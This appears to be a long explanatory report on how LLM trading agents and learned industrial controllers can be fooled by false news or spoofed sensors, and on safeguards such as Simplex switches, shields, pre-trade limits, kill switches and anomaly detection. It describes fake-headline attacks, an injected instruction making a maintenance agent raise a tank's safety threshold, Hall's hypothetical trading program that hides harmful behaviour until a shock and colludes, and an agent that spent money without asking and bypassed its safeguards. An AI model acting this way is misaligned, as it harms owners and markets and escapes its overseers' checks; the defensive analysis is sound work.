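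Given the original 2013 tweet, which named Barack Obama, Gemini sold only 28% of the time. When it didn't sell, this was usually because it recognised the old hoax. When the team changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold 96% of the time. A test that reuses famous hoaxes can therefore make a model seem better at judging news than it is.

The models differed more when there was no news. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

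### A simulated crash

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes, with their turns spread over that period. Other simulated traders knew the stock's true value and bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below it.

Under this rule, faster selling lowers the price more. If somebody sells 200 shares a second, the price drops until other traders buy 200 a second, which happens at a discount of $2.50. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes matches that rate, and it lowered the simulated price by 2.6%. Four hundred agents together hold the same number of shares but can sell them all in four minutes, at about 500 a second, which implies a discount of around $6. The simulated price fell by more than that, 9.6%, probably because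 the agents' orders arrived unevenly and the market became thinner as prices swung.

The team counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. After the invented report, DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200 and every run with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. With 400 agents, the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with doing nothing. An attacker who had sold borrowed shares beforehand could have bought them back cheaply near the bottom.

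Luna agents ignored price changes but crashed the market just as reliably, so selling at the same time was enough to cause a crash. Feedback mattered in two other tests, which involved no false news. In the first, the ten-minute sale that normally lowered the price by 2.6% caused a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, because they sold as the price fell. In the second, a larger sale modeled on the 2010 flash crash lowered the price by 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 23.7% with 800. With 800 Gemini agents, which bought some of the dips, the price fell by only 11.6%.

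### Which controls worked

The team tested three controls that the published designs lacked. A fast halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without calling the model. Hard limits capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. A corroboration rule let an agent act on news only if a second source confirmed it. For comparison, the team simulated the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks when the price stays at the edge of a permitted range.

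The table gives the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
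| All three new controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking a second source worked only against the false headline, because the other two shocks involved no news. The check also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. In practice, a second source may have copied the first, and all four historical hoaxes arrived through channels that looked genuine.

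In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the fake headline never triggered the exchange's trading pause. The orders arrived over four minutes, and the range used to trigger a pause moved down with the price.

The hard limits helped because they stopped agents from selling. An ordinary stop-loss instead sells once the price has fallen far enough. When a stop-loss at the same 3% replaced the limits, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and those agents sold too. Here *g* was above 1 because of a safety measure that would be sensible for one investor trading alone.

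The fast halt looks like the best single control here, but it also interrupted normal trading. In a calm hour, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. A looser threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. An attacker who learned the threshold might also try to trigger a halt to keep rival agents out of the market.

In the simulation, a trading halt protected investors even when the bad news was true. When the share's real value dropped by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners lost 4 to 6 percentage points more than if they had held on. With the fast halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

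### The assumptions behind the crash

The simulated market was small, and selling $12 million of shares in ten minutes moved the price by 2.6%, roughly as it would in a thinly traded stock. In markets up to ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a crash rose in proportion. For example, 1,500 agents always crashed a market five times as deep. That is only 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood, but each agent would have to hold $30,000 of the same share and follow the same model. If the proportion holds beyond the range Wang and Saxena tested, crashing a stock 100 times as deep would take about 30,000 such agents. Small, obscure companies therefore seem far more exposed than large ones.

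The result also depends on agents selling everything at once and on how they time their decisions. The team varied these and other assumptions for the fake headline.

| Change to the simulation | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many traders buying below true value | 0% | 100% |
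| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Three models mixed together | 92% | 100% |
| Decision cycles from one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

With most of the changes, it took more agents to crash the market. Varying the decision cycles helped most, because it spread the orders over a longer time, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Real agents' decision cycles could vary more, since some owners may want a decision only once a day.

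The agents were also much simpler than many real designs, since each used a single model call. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, two of the three groups of agents tested resisted most false stories. Wang and Saxena tried a prompt that imitated such a group, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager's advice, and DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases. But only one model read this imitated discussion, so the test didn't show whether several agents checking one another would also sell.

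The simulated market is probably too stable because its other traders always know the true value and never run out of money or become too afraid to trade. In 2010, many of the buyers withdrew when they were most needed.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The crash happens only if many agents react alike. If every firm used a different model and the models' mistakes were unrelated, one false signal would mislead only some firms. But Wang and Saxena cite several studies suggesting that the mistakes are related. In one, eight language models' stock price predictions tended to move together. In another, by Ross and colleagues, simulated traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and the more capable models acted more alike.

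A third study puts a number on the problem. Ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. In the standard formula, *n* equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters, a value of 1.4 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. At that level, adding more forecasters hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.5. A firm that asks several models to vote on a trade could therefore get much less protection than the number of votes suggests.

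Correlated predictions do not always lead to correlated trades. Two investors who both expect a share to fall may own different amounts of it, or one may plan to keep it for 20 years. The personalities in the simulation made trades somewhat less correlated, since agents playing long-term investors kept their shares after the headline.

### Concerns at central banks

In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described how markets could lose their variety of trading methods (Hall, 2024). He imagined two trading programs based on neural networks, one of which, "Val", estimates what assets are worth. If Val does this better than people, investors move their money to it and similar programs, and traders who use other methods leave the market. Prices become more accurate in normal times, but a surprise that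 misleads one program misleads nearly all of them.

Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had Nobel prize-winning founders and almost collapsed in 1998. When he joined the markets, many firms were hiring mathematicians to trade in a similar way.

The second program, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. Hall worried that it might learn that unstable markets are profitable and start to make shocks worse. Ordinary testing could miss the problem because Flo might behave normally until a shock arrives. He also expected such programs to learn to collude, citing simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which collusion made prices less informative.

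Hall presented all this as a thought experiment about future programs and said he was not seeing it in markets at the time. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. In a speech on 11 November 2026, he warned that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

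Firms were giving agents more freedom by then. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) cites a survey of financial firms, published in October by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 46% used agents that could take actions within set restrictions and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee concluded in November that firms still made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. It also warned that agents could cause trouble together even if each one worked as intended.

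Central banks do not yet have much of their own evidence about herding. In April 2026 the Bank of England said it would use simulations to study whether herding by AI agents could deepen sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). One such project is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. Researchers observe language-model agents acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The project's aims include finding out what makes the agents act alike and whether they amplify shocks under stress, according to a BIS poster for *Project Logos*. The BIS announced the project in June 2026 and lists it as ongoing.

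### Could AI agents make markets calmer?

AI agents could also make a market more varied. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* reports the Bank's view that better risk management and more personalised strategies could reduce herding. Someone near retirement and someone saving for a first home might receive different advice, whereas now both follow the same tip. Hall also thought it quite possible that AI would make markets more diverse and resilient at first, before firms settled on similar models.

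The simulation gives this argument some support. A market of Luna agents ignored the 2013 tweet because they waited for confirmation. Agents that decided less often also did less damage in the 2010-sized crash, because other traders had more time to buy. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 35.9% when they decided every minute, 24.6% when they decided every two minutes and 17.3% when they decided every four.

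However, using different models protects a market only if they respond differently to the attacker's signal. Mixing the three models reduced the 2010-sized fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, because Luna did not sell on price changes. Mixing made almost no difference after the fake headline, because all three usually sold in response to it. An attacker can test stories on several public models and choose one that misleads them all. The investor personalities also included a trend follower, which made Luna agents deepen the 2010-sized crash, something they had not done before.

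The most useful comparison, which neither side has yet made, is between agents and the traders they would replace. Wang and Saxena compared markets with agents to markets without them, but real agents will often replace people who panic and older programs that follow trends. An agent that sells on a false headline half as often as the investor it replaces could make the market safer, even though it is easy to fool. Project Logos plans to compare language-model agents with simple rule-based ones, which would be part of that comparison. Comparing them with human investors would be harder, because people who know they are in an experiment may not panic as they would with their own savings.

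## What limits the damage when a controller has been fooled?

A safeguard outside the model can limit the harm from a wrong output even if nobody notices the attack. For example, hospital pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers after surgery refuse doses above a set limit, because a patient may press the button too often. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses these pumps to show that a system can be safe even with an unsafe operator.

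Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". The safeguard has to be simple enough to check thoroughly, and the model must be unable to change it. Engineers cannot check a learned policy as thoroughly as a rule that compares one water level with one threshold. The Google cooling policy read 50 measurements, and even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10⁵⁰ combinations to test.

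Sometimes a safeguard can check the model's answer directly. In Sha's example, a fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a simple program checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, a slower, trusted program sorts the list instead. A physical controller's action is harder to judge, because nobody may know the best pump speed for the next five minutes. But the safeguard can still check whether the plant could recover after the action, which is easier than working out the best action.

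### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Sha helped to develop, has three parts: an advanced controller, a simple safe controller and a rule for switching between them. The advanced controller normally runs the plant, and the safe one takes over when the plant gets close to danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to perform as well as the advanced one. In a cooling plant, it could waste electricity as long as it kept the buildings cool.

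The system has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time.

Let *S* be a set of states from which the safe controller can always keep the plant out of danger, and in which it also keeps the plant within *S*. If the plant is in state *x* and the advanced controller proposes action *u*, a model of the plant predicts the next state, *F*(*x*, *u*). The switching rule is

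$$u_{\text{actual}} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } F(x,u) \text{ is in } S, \\ u_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Therefore, as long as the measured state *x* and the prediction *F* are accurate, a plant that starts in *S* stays there whatever the advanced controller proposes, even if that controller has been completely fooled.

Engineers can calculate *S* in advance or have the software simulate the safe controller before each action. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first method needs less computing during operation but can become impractical for complex systems. The second handles complex systems better, but long simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

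The best field evidence on limiting the damage comes from aircraft. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's control laws. Those laws had been in use for over 25 years when Sha described the design. The sophisticated controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

Some F-16 fighter jets have a system called Auto GCAS, which takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It can step in without identifying the cause of a dive, just as a Simplex switch can step in without detecting whether an attacker has fooled the controller.

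Evidence for learned controllers is more limited. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report that a Simplex design for mobile robots stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults, and that it also protected a controller trained to imitate examples.

### Where to put the switch in a water tank

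Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres. An AI controller decides when to fill it, and the water can rise by at most 0.5 metres a minute. The inlet valve takes one minute to close, and in the worst case water flows in at the full rate until it has closed. The safe controller only closes the valve.

The level can rise another 0.5 metres after the valve starts to close, so the switch must come by 9.5 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres, a reading of 9.3 may mean that the water is already at 9.5. The switch must then come when the reading reaches

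$$10 - (0.5 \times 1) - 0.2 = 9.3 \text{ metres.}$$

Software that checks the level only at intervals needs a further margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate this margin from the fastest possible change in the state and the time between checks. If the software checks every six seconds, the water can rise 0.05 metres between checks, which lowers the threshold to 9.25 metres.

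The rule prevents an overflow but not every costly mistake. A fooled controller could still fill the tank when electricity is most expensive, or start and stop the pump until it wears out. Small false readings sharply raised operating costs in the simulated water network described earlier. To prevent such losses, an operator needs further limits, such as on daily energy use or the number of pump starts.

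### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield monitors a controller's actions and blocks or corrects those that would break a formal rule. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes such rules as temporal logic, so they can cover sequences of events as well as single readings. The shield allows an action only if the system can still follow the rules whatever happens next, within the assumed limits.

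For example, a pump may have to rest for ten minutes after it stops, and the tank must never fall below 2 metres. If the town's water use can lower the level by 0.05 metres a minute, the tank could lose 0.5 metres while the pump rests. The shield therefore has to block any command to stop the pump when the level is below 2.5 metres, even if it is still above the 2-metre minimum.

A control barrier function limits how quickly a system may approach danger. It assigns each state a number, *h*, which is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. In the version used by Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, the next state must satisfy

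$$h(x_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x),$$

where γ is between 0 and 1. If *h* starts positive and every step satisfies this condition, it can never become negative. At each step, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller requested.

For the tank, let *h* be the distance from the water level up to 10 metres, and let γ be 0.2 for each one-minute step. Suppose the valve can now adjust the flow quickly. The water level may then rise by at most a fifth of *h* each minute.

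| Water level | Room left | Largest permitted rise in the next minute |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 9.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| 9.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| 9.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.02 m |

Filling from 7.5 to 9.5 metres takes about seven minutes under this rule, compared with four at full speed, but the flow slows gradually instead of stopping suddenly.

### What if the safety switch reads the same false data?

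All of these methods can fail if the safeguard relies on the same sensor that misled the controller. Suppose the switch acts when the tank's sensor reads 9.3 metres, and an intruder makes that sensor read 1 metre too low. When the switch acts, the water would be at 10.3 metres if the walls were high enough. By then the tank has been overflowing for more than half a minute, and it overflows for another minute while the valve closes. If the intruder replays old readings, as in the Stuxnet pressure attack, the switch may never act.

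Tan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a real drone. It had to stay within a square 6 metres across, and a barrier-function filter corrected any command that would take it outside. The team falsified a position measurement in four ways: fixing it at one value, adding noise, scaling it down, and shifting it by a constant. Although the filter was working, the drone left the square in every test except the one with added noise.

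The team then tested a filter that compared two sets of four position and speed measurements. It allowed for at most one false measurement, which could be any of the eight. The filter left out each measurement in turn and calculated which positions were consistent with recent readings from the others. It then chose a command that would be safe for all of those positions. In all four tests, the filter kept the drone inside the square or brought it back.

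The experiment was easier for the defence than a real attack on independent sensors would be, because the second set of measurements was a software copy of the first and the attacker changed only one of the two. The guarantee also holds only when some command is safe for every plausible position. When no such command existed, the drone was programmed to stop moving, which would not be safe for every kind of equipment.

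For the tank, a simple remedy is a float switch at 9.4 metres, wired directly to the valve. Rising water lifts the float and closes the valve, whatever readings arrive over the network. A second sensor of the same model on the same network would help less, because one software flaw or stolen password might expose both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because identical backups can share the same faults.

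### Triton and the need for separation

Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, controllers and valves. It plays no part in normal production and shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017, malware called Triton became the first to target such a system, according to *Triton (2017)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre.

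The attackers had already reached the control system that operators used to run the Saudi plant. They could have stopped production from there, according to Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems*. Instead they went on to the safety system, so the security company FireEye believed they wanted to cause as much damage as possible. With the safety system disabled, they could have pushed the plant into a dangerous state with nothing to shut it down.

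The attackers got in through a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that some controllers entered a safe state during the attempt to reprogram them, which caused the shutdown described earlier. The attackers triggered this by mistake, so the incident is only weak evidence that the safety system could have withstood a more careful attempt.

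One of Sha's conditions for a reliable safeguard is that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. Triton shows that the safeguard also needs protection from intruders. In an alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators to clean laptops from other networks before connecting them to the safety network, and to have an alarm sound whenever the physical key switch on a safety controller is set to allow programming.

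The same separation matters for an AI agent that maintains plant software. If the agent can edit the program that enforces the 9.3-metre rule, an attacker could inject an instruction that makes it raise the threshold to 11 metres before anyone operates the valve. The agent may need permission to read the limit, but not to change it.

### Limits on a trading program's orders

A trading firm can place a similar safeguard between its program and the exchange. Simple software accepts or rejects every order before it leaves the firm. These pre-trade checks compare a few numbers, which takes microseconds, so even fast traders can use them.

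Different limits stop different mistakes. The rules below are invented examples.

| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | No more than 5,000 shares | An order for a million shares | A thousand orders for 5,000 shares |
| Price | Within 5% of the last trade | Paying $15 for a $10 share | Paying too much after others have slowly raised the price |
| Position | Holdings of no more than $2 million | Buying the same share all day | Repeatedly buying and selling at a loss |
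| Daily loss | No new orders after losing $50,000 | Many small losing trades | A sudden fall in the price of shares already held |

Timber Hill's pricing program shows why a position limit is not enough. In the earlier example, it sold 1,040 shares and bought them all back, so each sequence left its position unchanged but lost it 1,250 kroner. A daily loss limit of 5,000 kroner would have stopped it after four sequences.

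A price limit has the same weakness as the switch on the tank. If it uses the data feed that the attacker has falsified, it may allow a trade at a terrible price, so it needs another source, such as a direct feed from the exchange. A position limit should likewise use the broker's records instead of the agent's record of its holdings, which attackers falsified in one of the experiments described earlier.

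A limit's effect also depends greatly on whether it blocks new orders or, like a stop-loss, sells automatically. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, automatic stop-loss selling made the crash much worse.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software failure cost Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software used fixed rules, and nobody attacked it. The SEC described the failure in a 2013 order against the firm.

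Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still present on the missed server. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the server kept sending small orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, losing Knight roughly $10 million a minute. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

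Knight's staff had no reliable way to stop it because they did not know the cause and had no procedure for disconnecting the system from the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there as well.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected these trades, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, and the firm lost roughly 7% of that. At the same rate, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000.

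An attacker could exploit a similar failure by taking the other side of the trades. Limits on individual orders also need to be combined with a limit on the total. Each of Knight's orders was small, so a size limit might have accepted every one.

### Kill switches and trading pauses

A kill switch stops one program or firm from acting. In trading, it usually cancels the program's outstanding orders and blocks new ones, either automatically or when a person activates it. It doesn't undo completed trades, so the firm still has to decide what to do with the shares it holds.

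A broker, exchange or payment company can also cut off an AI agent from outside. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton argues that withdrawing an agent's access to payment networks could serve as a kill switch, and suggests limiting the value or number of transactions from its wallet. The post cites an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user first. A $20 limit enforced by the payment company would have blocked that purchase, even though the agent had bypassed its own safeguards.

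Cryptocurrency weakens this approach, because an agent can make payments without a bank or card network. Denton replies that most economic activity still depends on regulated finance, and that regulators could monitor the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. But such monitoring may come too late to stop a theft from one crypto wallet to another. A limit offers little protection if a stranger can remove it, as may have happened with Grok's wallet.

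Circuit breakers restrict all trading in one stock or across the whole market. Under US rules adopted after the 2010 crash, most trades in large stocks must take place within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, the whole market pauses, usually for 15 minutes. A second pause follows at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

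| Mechanism | What it stops | Typical time before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | One order | Microseconds |
| Automatic kill switch | One program or firm | Milliseconds after its threshold |
| Manual kill switch | One program or firm | Seconds to minutes |
| Single-stock pause | All trading in one stock | 15 seconds at the edge of the range |
| Market-wide pause | Nearly all share trading | Almost immediately at its threshold, which may take minutes or hours to reach |

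A market-wide pause would not have saved Knight, because the S&P 500 barely moved that morning. Only the firm's own limits or kill switch could have acted on the total position early enough. Pauses give people time to check a false headline or a strange price, but they are mainly meant to protect the market. A single firm can fail long before a pause begins.

### Can people run the plant by hand?

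The last resort in a plant is often manual control. Operators at several water utilities have used it successfully against attackers, but it is unclear how many sites could run manually for long. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical operations could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

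The figure reflects practitioners' own judgement rather than tests of their plants. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that SANS sells training and that seven security vendors sponsored the survey. But it is worrying that so many did not know, because an operator can't base plans on a fallback that nobody has assessed.

Senior security executives were more confident. In a separate survey, all who answered expected production to continue after an attacker took over their company's entire office network. Of these, 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time, and 38% to run indefinitely on isolated industrial systems. The two groups answered different questions, and SANS did not say how many executives took part, so it is unclear exactly how far they disagree.

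Even 48 hours may be too short. In 31% of the ransomware incidents that practitioners reported, the affected facility or system was down for eight to 30 days, and in another 11% it was down for one to three months. Many sites also depend on a few experienced people, and 68% of respondents in the survey said losing one or two of them would delay the response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

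Practice would show whether manual control works, but plant managers and frontline operators have to attend only 58% of the exercises the executives described. In 2023, SANS reported that 56% of organisations had a documented plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident and had tested it in exercises. The two surveys don't show that preparedness has fallen, because having such a plan is easier than using it to keep a plant running for more than two days.

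The SANS question concerned the loss of central control, a much larger problem than losing an AI controller. A cooling plant that turns off its learned policy can return to ordinary automation, so nobody has to turn valves by hand. The plant should keep that older system in working order. Staff also need regular practice with manual control, because they may lose the skill while the AI does the routine work.

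### Lost performance and false stops

Every safety margin restricts normal operation. With a threshold of 9.25 metres, the tank's operator cannot normally use the top 0.75 metres. A less accurate sensor would need an even larger margin. Jäger and colleagues note that the advanced controller in a Simplex system can act only within the range that engineers can prove safe. A learned policy might save money by working near the limit, but a cautious switch would take over before the policy got that close.

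Frequent switching can also cause wear. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a Simplex system may switch rapidly near its threshold, and that barrier-function filters avoid this by making smaller corrections. Jäger and colleagues, however, list rapid switching as a drawback of safety filters. Whether it occurs probably depends on the design and how often the software updates, so an operator should test for it on the actual equipment.

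False stops are harder to avoid. A rule that checks a plant every minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so if it wrongly stops the plant once in 100,000 checks, it causes about five false stops a year. People may then turn the safeguard off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary climb would probably make pilots disable it. Its designers therefore ranked the requirements to do no harm and not interfere with the pilot above preventing collisions.

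Circuit breakers can cause problems of their own. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Investors who expected a pause had a reason to sell before it began. The regulator suspended the rule that week.

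### Triggering a stop on purpose

A safety system gives an attacker another way to cause disruption. In the tank example, an intruder could make the sensor read 3 metres too high. The switch would correctly follow its overflow rule, but it would close the valve when the water was really at 6.3 metres. If the town's use lowered the level by 0.1 metres a minute, the tank would be empty in just over an hour and the town would have no water.

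No public case seems to involve someone fooling an AI controller to trigger its safety system. The closest examples are shutdowns that followed ordinary intrusions. In May 2021, after ransomware infected its business network, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major US fuel pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid the attackers about $4.4 million. An extortionist can succeed without defeating a safety system if a shutdown is expensive enough to make the victim pay.

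The operator can make false stops harder to trigger by comparing several sensors, such as three independent level sensors on the tank, but this may also make real dangers easier to hide.

| The valve closes when | Sensors needed to force a false stop | Sensors needed to prevent a real stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reads too high | 1 | 3 |
| At least two read too high | 2 | 2 |
| All three read too high | 3 | 1 |

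The middle rule is a good choice when an unnecessary stop and a missed one are about equally harmful. If an overflow could kill someone and a stop would only waste an hour, the first rule is better.

Stopping may also be dangerous. During the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, which made the problem worse for the rest of the grid. The best response for one plant can be harmful when hundreds do the same, so a controller in such a system may need to reduce its output gradually or hold its last safe setting.

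Restarting needs a rule as well. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently after a switch, and proposes a way to return control to the advanced one. An automatic return limits the disruption from a false stop, but it also lets an attacker try again as soon as the plant recovers. Requiring a person to approve the restart prevents that but makes the interruption longer.

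An attacker has less reason to trigger a fallback that works nearly as well as normal operation. If someone forced the two cooling plants in the Google experiments back to their old rules, the plants would still keep the buildings cool but would use roughly 10% to 15% more energy. The extra energy use would annoy the owners, but few would pay a ransom to end it.

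## How can operators tell that a controller is being manipulated?

Hard limits and backup controllers reduce the harm from each attack, but an attacker who goes unnoticed can keep trying. Operators can look for signs of manipulation in the controller's inputs, the equipment's responses to commands, and the model's decisions. They can also keep changing the system so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated.

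### Small errors that add up

The residual test used in power grids checks one set of readings at a time, so it can miss a small error that repeats. A similar check on a water tank has the same weakness. Suppose software predicts the tank's level every minute from the previous reading, the pump's flow and the town's usual demand. The prediction is normally off by about 1 centimetre, and an alarm sounds if the reading differs from it by more than 4 centimetres. An intruder could keep each reading 2 centimetres above the prediction without setting off the alarm, and after an hour the reading would be 1.2 metres too high.

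A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds the gaps together. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) gives the running total as

$$C_k = \max(0,\ C_{k-1} + z_k - b),$$

where $z_k$ measures the gap at check *k* and *b* is an allowance for normal error. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, and the total then returns to zero.

For the tank, let *b* be 1.5 centimetres and the threshold 5. In normal operation, each check lowers the total by about half a centimetre, so it stays near zero. During the attack, each check raises it by half a centimetre. The alarm sounds after 11 minutes, when the reading is 22 centimetres too high. A smaller *b* would catch the attack sooner but cause more false alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to choose these settings for a given false-alarm rate.

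The test can still miss an attack, because each prediction starts from the previous reading, which may itself be false. A second gauge on a separate network avoids this problem by measuring the water directly. If the attack went on for an hour, the two gauges would differ by 1.2 metres. The operator would know that one of them was wrong but would need a third measurement, or a look inside the tank, to tell which.

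### Checking where news came from

No physical model can predict the news, so a trading firm needs other ways to check an agent's text inputs, such as recording each item's source and arrival time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* illustrates this with an invented case in which an altered headline reports an upgrade for the chipmaker NVIDIA. The agent stores the headline in its memory and buys 2,000 shares two days later, then another 1,000 two days after that. A reviewer can compare the stored headline with the publisher's own feed and see that the publisher never sent it. Few researchers keep such records. Among studies of data inputs and attribution, the survey found only one system, NextFund, that logged the path from evidence to trade.

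Source checks catch text altered on its way to the agent, but not false reports from genuine accounts, such as the 2013 tweet about the White House. To guard against those, a firm can require a second source, which worked well against a fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

Waiting for confirmation delays an agent's response to real news. Suppose this delay loses the agent's owner $100 whenever a report is true, while acting on a false report loses $1,000. Waiting is then worthwhile if more than one in 11 such reports is false. A firm could therefore require confirmation only for the kinds of news that attackers tend to fake, such as an unexpected arrest.

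The second source must be independent of the first. A company's regulatory filing is better evidence than another website's version of the same story, although the filing may arrive hours later.

### A secret signal in the commands

An intruder who replays old readings, as Stuxnet did, can pass any test that checks only whether the readings look normal. Dynamic watermarking instead checks whether the readings respond to the controller's current commands. The operator adds a small random signal to the commands and looks for its effect in the readings.

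*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) explains why the signal has to be secret. An intruder who controls a sensor and knows every command can simulate the plant, add realistic noise and report readings that look normal. If the commands contain random changes that the intruder doesn't know, the simulated readings won't show the effects of those changes. This defense works even if the intruder knows how large the changes usually are, as long as the actual values stay secret.

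Suppose a pump's software tosses a coin every minute and secretly raises or lowers the flow by 2 litres a second, depending on the result. In a tank with a floor area of 60 square metres, this moves the level by 2 millimetres. Random errors of about 10 millimetres hide the effect in any one reading, but the software can multiply each unexpected change in level by +1 or −1, depending on the coin, and average the results. The average settles near 2 millimetres if the readings are genuine, but near zero if they are replayed, because the old changes are unrelated to the current coin tosses.

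After *n* readings, the typical error in this average is 10/√*n* millimetres. It takes 400 readings, or almost seven hours, to reduce the error to half a millimetre and make the two cases easy to tell apart. A signal four times as strong would need only 25 readings but would disturb the pump more.

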